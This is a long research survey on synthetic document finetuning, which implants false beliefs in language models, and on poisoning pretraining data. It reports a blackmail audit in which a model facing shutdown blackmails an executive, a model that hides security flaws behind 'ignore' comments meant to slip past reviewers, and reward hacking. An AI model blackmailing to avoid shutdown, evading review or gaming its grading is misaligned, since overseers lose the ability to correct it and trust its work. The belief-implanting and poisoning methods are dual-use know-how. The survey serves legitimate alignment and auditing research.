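After training on 40,000 documents about one subject, a model tends to bring that subject up. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, in which an advisory committee to the US drug regulator unanimously endorsed it. When a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model used Relyvrio as an example. The researchers also detected this bias in a smaller model's activations. They compared its activations on ordinary web pages before and after finetuning, and the average difference corresponded to words about the implanted subject.

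This bias makes sense as a way of lowering the training loss. If every document is about hot ovens, a model predicts the opening words better by expecting hot ovens from the start. Slocum and colleagues therefore mix the 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, for which that expectation is wrong. They also put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and mask it, which means leaving it out of the loss. If the tag takes up the first $k$ tokens of a document with $T$ tokens, the loss is

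$$-\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}\log q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. The model reads the tag but never has to produce it. It can learn that hot ovens are a likely subject after the tag without coming to expect them elsewhere.

The model mostly didn't learn to expect 450°F only after the tag, though in principle it could have, much as the small transformers of Joshi and colleagues learned which answers to expect from which sources. The tag and the web pages greatly reduced stray mentions but had little effect on belief in the fact. Stray mentions increased when the researchers left out the web pages, and belief weakened when they included the tag in the loss. Even with both precautions, the models brought up the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

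### Why variety matters

Forty thousand paraphrases of the universe context would be easier to produce than forty thousand different documents. Slocum and colleagues tested whether paraphrases would work as well by keeping the corpus size fixed and varying the number of distinct prompts used to write it. At one extreme, the whole corpus consisted of paraphrases. Variety made little difference when they asked the model directly about the fact, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in other contexts. An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this pattern. Models trained on a million tokens of paraphrases did about as well as models trained on a million tokens of documents at choosing between descriptions of the true and false worlds.

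A likely explanation is that a model can predict paraphrases by learning one passage and its variants, so it has to use the oven temperature only in sentences about oven temperature. To predict an oven manual, a bakery's safety notice and a customer's complaint about a burnt crust, it has to combine the temperature with other things it has learned. Slocum and colleagues give much the same explanation, that diverse documents force the model to integrate the fact broadly, but the experiment measured only the model's answers.

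The form of the text also affects how well a model learns a fact. Slocum and colleagues found that plain expository passages worked less well than realistic documents with the same total number of tokens. In related experiments by Sutradhar and Roger, adding short questions and answers to the training data didn't increase the belief rate. They attribute this to the lack of reasoning in such examples, which gives the model no practice in using the fact.

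Variety takes deliberate effort because a language model that writes thousands of documents tends to repeat itself. In one set of synthetic documents, the name Sarah Chen appeared 439,000 times. Sutradhar and Roger vary their documents with a grid that combines 18 document types, six styles, three lengths and four ways of treating the fact: stating it outright, assuming it as background, mentioning it in passing or elaborating on it.

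### Does the model use the fact?

Slocum and colleagues measured generality, a model's use of an implanted fact in contexts that don't mention it. They trained a separate model on each of 24 false facts, nine of them egregious and five from each of the other plausibility classes. In downstream tasks, the model produces work in which the fact matters, such as code for a smart oven or a web page with a cake recipe. The other two tests are the questions about indirect consequences (causal implications) and the rough calculations (Fermi estimates) already mentioned. A Fermi estimate depends on the fact through several steps. In their example, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

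For comparison, the researchers gave the unmodified model a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. For each fact, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, then used the most effective one.

On downstream tasks, prompting and SDF both produced high belief rates for subtle facts and for events before and after the cutoff, but lower rates for egregious facts. Both methods also changed the models' estimates and their answers about consequences. Weight editing largely failed on all three tests. The results for events after the cutoff are the least informative because the original model already favoured many of the false versions.

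One of the subtle facts shows that an implanted claim can affect a model's answers on a range of tasks. In its universe context, an invented Dr Elena Marconi has discovered that traders unconsciously prefer prices at ratios derived from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked for help with a failing trading program, the finetuned model proposed building in this effect and cited Marconi. It also recommended more psychology in a finance degree because of the effect. When it estimated tuition income from courses that combine the two subjects, it attributed part of the demand to brain scans invented in the universe context. The prompted model also used the invented theory in all three cases. The edited model never mentioned the theory. Its trading plan included Fibonacci levels, but these are a real trading tool.

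However, the questions contain cues, and the model might not have brought up the theory without them. The trading task includes a remark that small investors seem to place their orders around certain percentage levels. The tuition question is about what has driven demand since 2018, the year of Marconi's supposed discovery. Direct questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean produced about the same belief rates as English ones, which is stronger evidence that the model has learned more than a set of English sentences.

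Prompting does about as well as SDF on these tests, so high scores can't show that a model holds a fact more deeply than it holds an instruction. But prompted models often abandon the fact when someone challenges it, and models trained with SDF do so less often.

### Knowing a fact without using it

The precautions against stray mentions can also keep a model from using an implanted fact when it should. Researchers who use SDF to build safety tests have found that a model may answer direct questions in line with the fact but ignore it during a task. To make the fact come up more easily, they have left out the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages too.

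Another remedy is to write documents closer to the task. If the implanted claim is that European regulators prefer cautious programming, and the task is to reorganise a TypeScript program, documents about what regulators require in TypeScript programs may work even if general documents about regulators have no effect. Putting the test's own prompts in front of the training documents worked best, but in some models it damaged ordinary conversation, and their replies began to read like web pages. It also makes a good result harder to interpret, since the model may have learned how to respond to that test rather than a fact it can apply elsewhere.

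Sutradhar and Roger point out that SDF can also harm a model in ways unrelated to the fact. One common fault is that the model starts a reply normally but fails to stop, and continues into random words or something like a web document. This happened in 2 to 10% of outputs in some experiments with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and almost never with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. Adding a stop signal to the end of each training document did not fix the problem.

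*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also finds a gap between how models answer direct questions and how they behave in tasks. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' sentiment shifted on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour in downstream tasks didn't change. In a separate experiment, the researchers finetuned models on liberal or conservative conversations instead of synthetic documents. The resulting shift in political views was weaker on topics further from the training data, but it still affected results on a task that measured gender bias.

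This seems to conflict with the broad effects that Slocum and colleagues found, but the tasks may explain much of the difference. A program for a smart oven has to include a temperature, so a model that has learned 450°F can easily use it there. A critical view of factory farming doesn't determine the answer to most practical requests.

Model size may also matter. According to *what happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with 3 billion parameters consistently extended an implanted fact to related beliefs, but it also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion parameters changed the control beliefs less, but it didn't always change the related ones much.

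Implanted claims may also fail to influence what a model learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in other ways too. To try to prevent this, they trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models did describe it favourably, but their behaviour still worsened broadly after they learned to reward hack. Telling the models during the later training that reward hacking was acceptable prevented the problem. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can predictably steer later learning when it adds a new association, but struggles to override one the model already has. This distinction resembles the one between novel and dissonant facts.

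A model may also use a claim that it can identify as false. Wang and colleagues implanted in a model the false claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment saying to ignore it. They also gave the model a system prompt telling it to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. The model sometimes added such comments to its code. But when it had to choose between a true description of the world and one that included the false claim, it almost never chose the false one. Using a claim is therefore weak evidence of belief when the model has a reason to act on the claim even without believing it.

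### One model for any fact

Ordinary SDF needs a new corpus and a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger avoid this with prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains a single model to accept any fact in a tag. The method extends the masked tag. Each document follows a tag that contains its false fact, and the loss covers only the document. Because the fact varies across the training data, the model can learn a general rule that the text after a tag agrees with the tag, even when the tag contains a fact the model has never seen.

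The researchers trained their main model, the open Qwen3-8B, on about 500 documents for each of 1,025 false facts. They added documents about true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. To teach the model to behave normally when the tag had no bearing on the question, they also included ordinary requests paired with the original model's answers. These requests had no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact. Without them, false beliefs appeared in untagged conversations far more often than with ordinary SDF.

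When the method works, the model treats the supplied fact as something it remembers. In one example, the tag contains the false fact that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and a user asks how old the company is. The model writes in its reasoning that it remembers Apple being founded in 1995, assumes that the current year is 2023, and answers 28.

The ability grows with the number of training facts. On simple questions about unseen facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Beyond the first 100 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1 on average. Every fact came with 100 documents, so the larger runs also had more text and more training steps. More text alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because in a smaller experiment with 40 facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from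 100 to 500 raised the rate of belief without any mention of the prompt from 0.28 to only 0.32.

The headline rates may be somewhat too high. When Sutradhar and Roger count only answers that never name the prompt as their source, they report a rate of about 0.54 after training on 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. Even this stricter count seems to include some doubtful cases. One sample answer it includes dates the creation of the Python programming language "as per the given account", which echoes the user's question. The test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. On facts from two public datasets, the stricter rate was lower, rising from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

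On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the model came close to models trained with ordinary SDF on the same fact, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. Its earlier training didn't cover those events, so it tended to cite the prompt as its source. It also cited the prompt more often in downstream tasks. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming its source, reduced these mentions. But that stage trained nearly the same behaviour that the belief rate measures, so the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more firmly.

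The method has not yet proved useful in safety audits. Sutradhar and Roger tried it in a scenario where an email assistant can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. They used a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, that had been through both stages of training. The model blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 runs with no added fact and in 8 of 120 when they used the tag to state that the situation was real, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

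The larger model was also less likely to treat supplied facts as its own knowledge. After prompt-conditioned SDF on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of unseen facts in simple questions, but the share of the time it did so without citing the prompt was at most 20%, so it had mostly learned to follow the tag. If more capable models are generally better at tracking where information came from, the method may work least well on the models auditors most need to test.

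## What decides whether the false version is learned

A single recipe calling for 450°F in the training data is unlikely to make a model recommend that temperature, but finetuning on 40,000 documents about it probably will. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how much false text the model is trained on, how plausible the claim was given its earlier training, and how much text gives the true version. Signs that a source is unreliable also matter, but less than one might expect.

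### How much false text it takes

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 synthetic documents. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, models showed high belief in subtle falsehoods and in false events from before the knowledge cutoff, both on open questions and on multiple-choice questions that offered the true and false versions. Adding more documents still increased belief in egregious falsehoods, and it raised belief on a harder test in which the model reads full descriptions of the true and false worlds and judges which is more likely to be real.

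Wang and colleagues trained models on between 10,000 and 80,000 documents. In every model they tried, belief in the false facts rose with the number of documents. Training Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents several times also increased belief on all their tests.

Repetition is a good substitute for new documents only when the claim is fairly plausible. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and varied the number of distinct documents. A much smaller corpus read many times worked about as well as the full one for the more plausible facts, but less well for egregious ones. For example, the model's belief that reviewers skip code marked "ignore" was 80% on open questions when it read 40,000 documents once, but 50% when it read 2,000 documents 20 times each.

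The amount of false text needed also depends on its form. Tian and Rizoiu trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on single sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 500 false sentences per country, each model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. After 1,000, both preferred the false capital every time.

The lower dose had already changed the underlying probabilities a great deal, even though these figures suggest a threshold. Tian and Rizoiu computed a margin for each fact, the average log probability per token of the false answer minus that of the true one. In the smaller model, 500 sentences moved this margin from −18.4 to −0.15 for the facts the model still got right, and from −16.4 to +0.30 for the facts it got wrong. For the facts it still got right, the true answer was now only about 16% more probable per token than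 the false one, a change that would not show up in a test of which answer is more probable.

The same problem affects Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka's claim in *Layer of Truth* (2025) that false beliefs appear abruptly. They continued pretraining Qwen models on false versions of common facts and saw long plateaus followed by sudden flips. They infer that a false association stays latent until exposure passes a critical level. But they plotted the share of facts for which the false answer was more probable than the true one, and this share can jump even if the probabilities change smoothly. When all the training text was false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. They put this at roughly 100,000 tokens, although their settings allow up to a million tokens in that many steps.

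### False claims in a pretraining corpus

Documents about any one falsehood make up a tiny part of pretraining text. Most research on tampering with training data concerns backdoors, in which an attacker plants a trigger phrase and the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains it. A learned false claim needs no trigger, because any question on the subject can bring it out.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied planted text without triggers. They added text written as public discussions that favoured one of two named entities, then measured how often the model preferred that entity. The results below are for their smallest model (65 million parameters), averaged over three pairs of entities. Instruction tuning is finetuning on examples of requests and good replies.

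| Planted share of tokens | Preference after pretraining | Preference after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 56.5% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% |

Larger pretrained models showed roughly the same effect as smaller ones, especially when the planted share was higher, but less of it remained in larger models after instruction tuning. About 40% of the effect survived in the smallest model, and under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

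Even 0.001% of a trillion-token corpus is 10 million tokens, more than Slocum and colleagues needed to implant their more plausible facts. The two amounts are not equivalent, since finetuning concentrates the false text at the end of training. A preference for one entity is also not the same as belief in a false statement, because a model might favour a name partly from having seen it more often.

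Tian and Rizoiu tested real misinformation from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, and 24 had been charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers continued a model's training on 256,000 tokens of text, 1.76% of which came from 100 passages in the posts. They then asked the trained models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, using 12 prompts, ten of which didn't mention arson. Of the 36 answers, 15 claimed that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts.

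The posts contained two errors, an inflated number and a false account of what the police had done, and the models could learn either without the other. Tian and Rizoiu separated the errors by rewriting the passages. When the passages used the phrase "arrests for arson", the models asserted such arrests in 58.3% of responses if the number was the correct 24, and in 66.7% if it was 183. When the passages described charges instead, the models never asserted arrests for arson, but they repeated the number 183 in 41.7% of responses if the passages included it.

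The models also gave the exact number less often as training continued. In the study of the original posts, 183 appeared in 22 of 48 replies at an early checkpoint and in 3 of 48 at the end. Most of the numbers that replaced it were still far above 24, though models trained on neutral text often overestimated the figure too.

Standard benchmarks can miss this kind of learning. After Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false capitals, its score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell by 4.39 points. A model trained the same way on the true capitals lost almost as much, and the difference of 0.31 points could easily be chance. The drop reflects the extra training and doesn't indicate that the new facts were false.

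### How plausible the claim was beforehand

Besides sorting facts into plausibility classes, Slocum and colleagues tried to measure plausibility using the model itself, before training it on the false facts. They first asked it to rate each of the 24 facts from 1 (inconceivable) to 10 (true), but these ratings only weakly predicted implantation success.

The original model's probabilities were a better predictor. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option, and averaged the normalised log probability it assigned to the false one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating this average to the belief rate after finetuning. For most of their tests, the curve accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in belief rate between facts. Before writing any documents, researchers can therefore estimate with little compute how hard a fact will be to implant.

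The correlation uses the final belief rate, not the change in belief, so it doesn't show how strongly prior knowledge resists training. The original model already favoured many of the false events set after the cutoff, so those events would have high final belief rates even if the documents had little effect.

Results on the comparison test support the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues finetuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, belief on this test was highest for false events after the cutoff, lower for those before it, and lowest for egregious claims, such as that the answer to a sum depends on where in the world it is calculated.

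In two studies, larger or more capable models were no less likely to believe implanted false facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found that belief stayed level or rose with size. Wang and colleagues found roughly constant belief in egregious false facts across three Claude models of increasing capability. Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of finetuning data. If so, this may offset their firmer knowledge of the true fact.

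Churina and colleagues found that answers shifted further towards the false version for concrete, widely known facts than for specialised or dated ones. Plausibility could still matter, because they deliberately chose credible false answers even for well-known facts, such as Marseille for the capital of France or tiger for the fastest animal. The experiment therefore varied the familiarity of the truth more than the plausibility of the false answer. It also covered only 52 items, too few to establish much about which kinds of fact are vulnerable.

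### When true and false versions compete

Churina and colleagues also varied how much of the training text was false, using 10%, 50%, 90% and 100%. They wrote each fact and its false counterpart in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum posts. They then trained models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on these mixtures and sorted the models' responses into correct, false and ambiguous.

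At 10% false text, the models gave the false answer in 5 to 9% of responses, and at 50%, in 27 to 33%. At 90% and 100%, the figure was above 55% for every model size and peaked at about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract suggests that 50% false text is enough to flip over 55% of responses, but the detailed results don't support this. The share of ambiguous responses mostly stayed between 25 and 35%, so false text mainly replaced correct answers with false ones and did not make ambiguous answers noticeably more common.

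These results are close to what frequency matching predicts. If 30% of responses were ambiguous in every condition, then about 7 to 13% of the unambiguous responses were false when 10% of the text was false, and about 39 to 47% were false when half of it was. The models had already been trained on the true versions of these facts during pretraining, which may explain why slightly fewer than half of the answers were false in the evenly mixed condition. But pretraining had only a small effect compared with the recent, concentrated text.

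Some of the false text was compatible with the truth. For a question about the rubber object that hockey players hit, the false answer was "ball" instead of "puck", but several of the training passages described street hockey, which people do play with a ball. A model could learn from these passages without losing anything it had learned about ice hockey. The corpus also contained only these facts, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a large amount of unrelated text diluted both versions.

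The order of the text matters as well as the proportions. If a model reads the false version first, leaving it out of later training may not restore the truth. Tian and Rizoiu continued training their models on text that left out the affected countries, and the models then produced a false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Wang and colleagues found that finetuning on mathematical reasoning did not weaken implanted beliefs. The fading bushfire figure shows that a false detail can disappear during further training, but this doesn't happen reliably.

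Training on the true statements corrects direct answers. After 2,048 updates on true capitals, Tian and Rizoiu's models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. The researchers used a guessing game to test whether the models could use the restored facts. In the game, a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight city cards, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions about groups of four cities. With the corrected models, the rule picked the right card 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from chance. With models trained on only true statements before the same corrective training, it picked the right card 88.4% of the time.

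In that experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones. When the researchers added false statements beside the true ones, accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% before correction to 82.7% after it. Keeping some true text in the corpus may therefore protect more than the direct answer. The comparison can't establish this, because the first experiment also reassigned capitals in a cycle among the countries. Tian and Rizoiu say they still need to vary these conditions one at a time.

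### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

People are more likely to believe a newspaper they have found accurate than one they have found inaccurate. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether ordinary finetuning can produce a similar tendency in a language model.

They gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz", and finetuned the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model. Some of the training text was definitions that linked an alias to a name. The rest was questions and answers that used only the alias, such as a question about what xyz did, with the answer "queen". Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. One tag marked definitions that always agreed with the answers, and the other marked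 definitions that never did, such as one that linked an alias to Socrates when the answers described someone else.

In a second round of finetuning, the model read new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but no questions or answers. It then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked only for the name behind an alias. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the tag affected how much it used a definition elsewhere.

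The tags' influence depended on how accurately they indicated whether a definition was right. When definitions with either tag were right half of the time, the model didn't distinguish between the tags. When the tags were accurate for 95% of definitions, the model relied on them more than on whether a particular definition agreed with the questions and answers, so a false definition with the trusted tag influenced it more than a true one with the distrusted tag.

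One possible explanation involves gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. If the model takes a small training step of size $\eta$ on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_q^{\top} \nabla L_d$$

where $L_d$ is the loss on the definition and $L_q$ the loss on the question. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that improves prediction of the definition also improves the answer to the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these directions during the first round, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. The gradients of definitions and questions were already more similar for the reliable tag. The researchers don't know what produced this similarity.

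It seems less likely that the model stores each definition with its tag and checks the tag when it answers. In the standard version of the experiment, simple classifiers could not identify which tag an alias's definition had carried from the model's activations during a question.

The effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, and it first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters. When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen, than on those with the reliable tag. They have no explanation for this. On that test, the evidence that a model learns less from a discredited source is stronger than the evidence that it learns more from a trusted one. All the experiments used small artificial datasets.

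Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in synthetic document finetuning. They rewrote their finished documents to cite well-known people and institutions, to cite believable fictional ones, or to remove all such names. The three versions implanted facts equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, especially the comparison test, but it also made the documents more generic, so credibility may not be the reason.

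The two studies probably got different results because the source was useful for prediction in only one of them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model had just been trained on thousands of examples in which the tag indicated whether a definition was useful. In Slocum and colleagues' corpora, every document supported the same false claim, whoever it cited, so the source would not have helped the model predict the text. Pretraining could still have taught the model to learn less from obscure institutions, but the experiment showed no sign of this.

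Slocum and colleagues had Claude revise poor drafts with a different aim each time. Making the documents more consistent with the universe context, or more direct in stating it, substantially increased belief, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

### Text that admits it is false

Slocum and colleagues placed a sentence at the top of every training document warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the warning also summarised the false world the documents described and pointed out which parts were untrue. A third version called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". Each warning reduced belief in egregious false facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily recognised from the warnings that they were false.

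The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt described the false world, stated that it was false, and told the model to act as if it were true. After they removed the prompt for testing, the model no longer endorsed the false claims.

| Addition to the training text | Effect on egregious facts | Effect on more plausible facts |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in a document | Lowers belief | Little or none |
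| Warning in a conversation | Lowers belief | None |
| Instruction to pretend, in a document | Prevents belief | Lowers it substantially on the comparison test |
| Instruction to pretend, in a conversation | Prevents belief | Prevents belief |

A model can learn false facts even from documents it rates as artificial. Slocum and colleagues had the original Llama model rate how machine-generated 40 documents without warnings looked. On most subjects it rated them as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with an explicit warning, but finetuning on them still implanted the facts. The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about synthetic document finetuning before implanting a fact as usual, and the resulting belief was no weaker.

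Slocum and colleagues leave open why recognizing a claim as false doesn't prevent a model from learning it. The model may fail to assess the documents during training, or it may assess them and absorb the claims anyway. The training loss suggests why either is possible. When a warning precedes a document, the model can lower its loss by learning either that cakes bake at 450°F or that documents with such a warning give 450°F. Both lessons predict the training text equally well. The first, broader lesson would raise the loss only on text that gives 350°F without a warning, and the training data contain little or no such text. For an egregiously false claim, the broader lesson conflicts with more of what the model already knows, which may make the narrower one easier to learn.

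This explanation fits what Sutradhar and Roger found. They had to include ordinary untagged requests in their training data to keep false beliefs out of untagged conversations. A warning may likewise need to come with examples of how the model should respond when there is no warning.

Even a plain denial inside the sentence has a limited effect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a variant of their experiment in which they replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not", and finetuned a model only on these definitions. The model was better at naming the person behind an alias when the definition used "is", but "is" gave no advantage on questions about the person's attributes, such as the country they had lived in.

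The instruction to pretend also told the model that the facts were false, so its success needs a different explanation. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training with this instruction changes the part of the model responsible for role-play but not its ordinary answers. A simpler possibility is that the model could predict the false replies from the system prompt, which contained a full description of the false world, without storing anything new in its weights. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the longer warnings also summarised the false world and did not prevent learning.

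Training can also weaken a model's ability to recognise the documents as artificial. After finetuning, Slocum and colleagues' models rated the documents about their own implanted fact as more realistic than the original model did. For some of the more plausible facts, including a false history of a drug's approval, the finetuned models rated the synthetic documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

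## Whether learned falsehoods survive scrutiny

After training, a model that recommends 450°F for a cake may now answer many baking questions differently, or it may only have learned to give that number when asked about ovens. To find out which, researchers challenge the model, let it reason for longer and examine its activations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that one would test for any other belief with the same methods, so the usual doubts about role-play and context apply too. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a LessWrong post, argues that measurement is the core problem, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of clear beliefs that are easy to check.

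### Challenging the model

Slocum and colleagues challenged their finetuned models in three ways. First, they used a system prompt to tell the model that it was "just finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense and first principles. Second, they gave the model a text containing the implanted claim, asked it to identify what was false in the text, and then had it answer the original question again. Third, they had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim over four turns of conversation and point out contradictions that follow from it.

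A warning in the system prompt lowered belief in the false claims only slightly. When models had to criticise a text, they usually failed to find the false claim if it was subtle or concerned a recent event, but their belief in egregious claims fell substantially. In debates, models kept believing the claims in most of the plausibility classes, and often cited details from the universe context to try to persuade their opponent. Models that had only read the claim in a system prompt were much more likely to give it up, and beliefs implanted by weight editing also did not hold up when challenged.

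In August 2022, before the knowledge cutoff, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution, but the synthetic documents reported that it had passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the finetuned model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model corrected the result. When asked to find the error in a text that gave the false result, the finetuned model made a confused remark about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the error and added that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment.

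The Kansas debate was a fairly easy test. Much of the opponent's case was that such a narrow win could not have changed the law so quickly. The finetuned model agreed that the margin was narrow and explained why the ban had taken effect anyway. Someone who correctly remembered a narrow result could have answered the same way.

A model can also use a false claim in one test and reject it in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity uses it to solve physics problems. It would calculate that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth, when the correct figure is a quarter. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. The model had therefore kept enough correct physics to recognise the error, but did not use it when it only had to apply a formula.

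The request itself may have helped, since stating that the text contains a false belief gives the model a reason to pick out the least plausible claim. Models also gave up more false beliefs when the prompt attributed the text to another model than when it attributed the text to them.

### Argument and evidence

Slocum and colleagues also confronted the models with real facts that contradicted the implanted ones. This did not remove the implanted beliefs. The models often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding", which was vague enough to be consistent with both. Surrounding a question with up to ten irrelevant and provocative clauses didn't lower belief either, which suggests that the finetuned answer is more than a reflexive response to a direct question.

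Detailed evidence had a much larger effect. When the finetuned model searched the web in a simulated task and found a full description of the true world, its belief in the implanted fact fell substantially. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, giving the original model a search result that described the false world. For most kinds of fact, the original model moved towards the falsehood about as far as the finetuned model had moved towards the truth. Both models seem to have adopted what they read in an apparently authoritative source, so the first result may not mean that the finetuned model had known the truth all along. An implanted belief may therefore not last long in a model that can look things up.

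Sutradhar and Roger used a simpler test of persistence. They asked a model whether a statement was accurate, then told it that reliable sources disagreed, and finally told it to correct itself because they had checked authoritative references. They counted the belief as held only if the model asserted the false fact at first and again after both rebuttals. In one conversation, a model with a false founding date for Netflix in its tag replied each time that the statement was accurate, citing unnamed historical records and biographies.

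Models trained by ordinary SDF on a single fact retained it most often. Prompt-conditioned models, which are given the fact in a tag, did less well, but better than the original model with the same tag. They did worst on egregious facts and events after the knowledge cutoff.

A model might also keep defending a false fact because finetuning has made it less responsive to correction in general. This is unlikely for Slocum and colleagues' models, which readily changed their answers when they found a detailed source through web search. For the models in Sutradhar and Roger's test, it would help to know how often they defend true facts under the same pressure, since the rebuttals they faced contain no evidence.

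### Is the model pretending?

A model that was only playing a role might pass all of these tests if the role included defending the claim. To check this, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a false fact was true. It pretended well on direct questions, but its belief rate dropped when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. They then wrote scenarios in which a wrong answer would cause harm, so pretending would conflict with the model's training to avoid harm. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the pretending model endorsed the falsehood much less often than the finetuned model did.

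This is good evidence that the finetuned model isn't behaving like a model told to pretend. It could still be playing a role that training has made automatic, since it would then have no instruction to set aside.

The researchers also asked finetuned models directly what false information they had learned. Models trained on synthetic documents alone could sometimes name the subject, but they named it about as often when told that the information was true. They seem to have named it because training had made it prominent, and their answers are not evidence that they recognised it as false. When the training data also included the masked tag and ordinary web pages, the models almost entirely lost the ability to name the subject.

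Asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs worked better. The synthetic documents use words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so a model can learn to associate the implanted fact with surprise without learning that the fact is false.

### Longer reasoning

More time to think might let a model discover that a false claim conflicts with other things it knows. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, an open model trained to reason before it answers. They implanted six facts, two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the cutoff, and lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways:

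- asking for between 0 and 30 steps of thought
- asking for increasingly rigorous analysis
- asking it to think aloud for a simulated period, from five seconds to a full working day
- forcing it to use a fixed number of tokens, by cutting off long reasoning and preventing short reasoning from ending

In every case, the researchers told the model to question the reliability of its knowledge and look for contradictions. None of the methods consistently reduced its belief in the false facts. More reasoning also didn't help much when the model had full descriptions of the true and false worlds and had to choose between them. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 reasoning tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that.

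The model's reasoning sometimes included the true version of a fact. One answer about cakes mentioned that baking at 350°F is common advice, but still gave 450°F as the temperature. The model reversed conclusions from early in its reasoning in at most 10% of cases for any fact. On egregious facts, these reversals were usually from the false version to the true one, but on more plausible facts they were usually from the true version to the false one.

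Slocum and colleagues suggest that current reasoning training gives models little reason to question their factual beliefs. They add that future models may learn to do so, in which case the result would not apply to them. Reasoning without new information may also have limits. A model that has read 40,000 documents recommending a 450°F oven can recall many supporting details, such as the crust that temperature is supposed to produce, and more reasoning gives it more opportunities to use them.

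### What truth probes find

The behavioural tests don't show whether the model's activations still represent the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues tested this with two kinds of truth probe, starting with the ordinary kind, which is trained on general knowledge.

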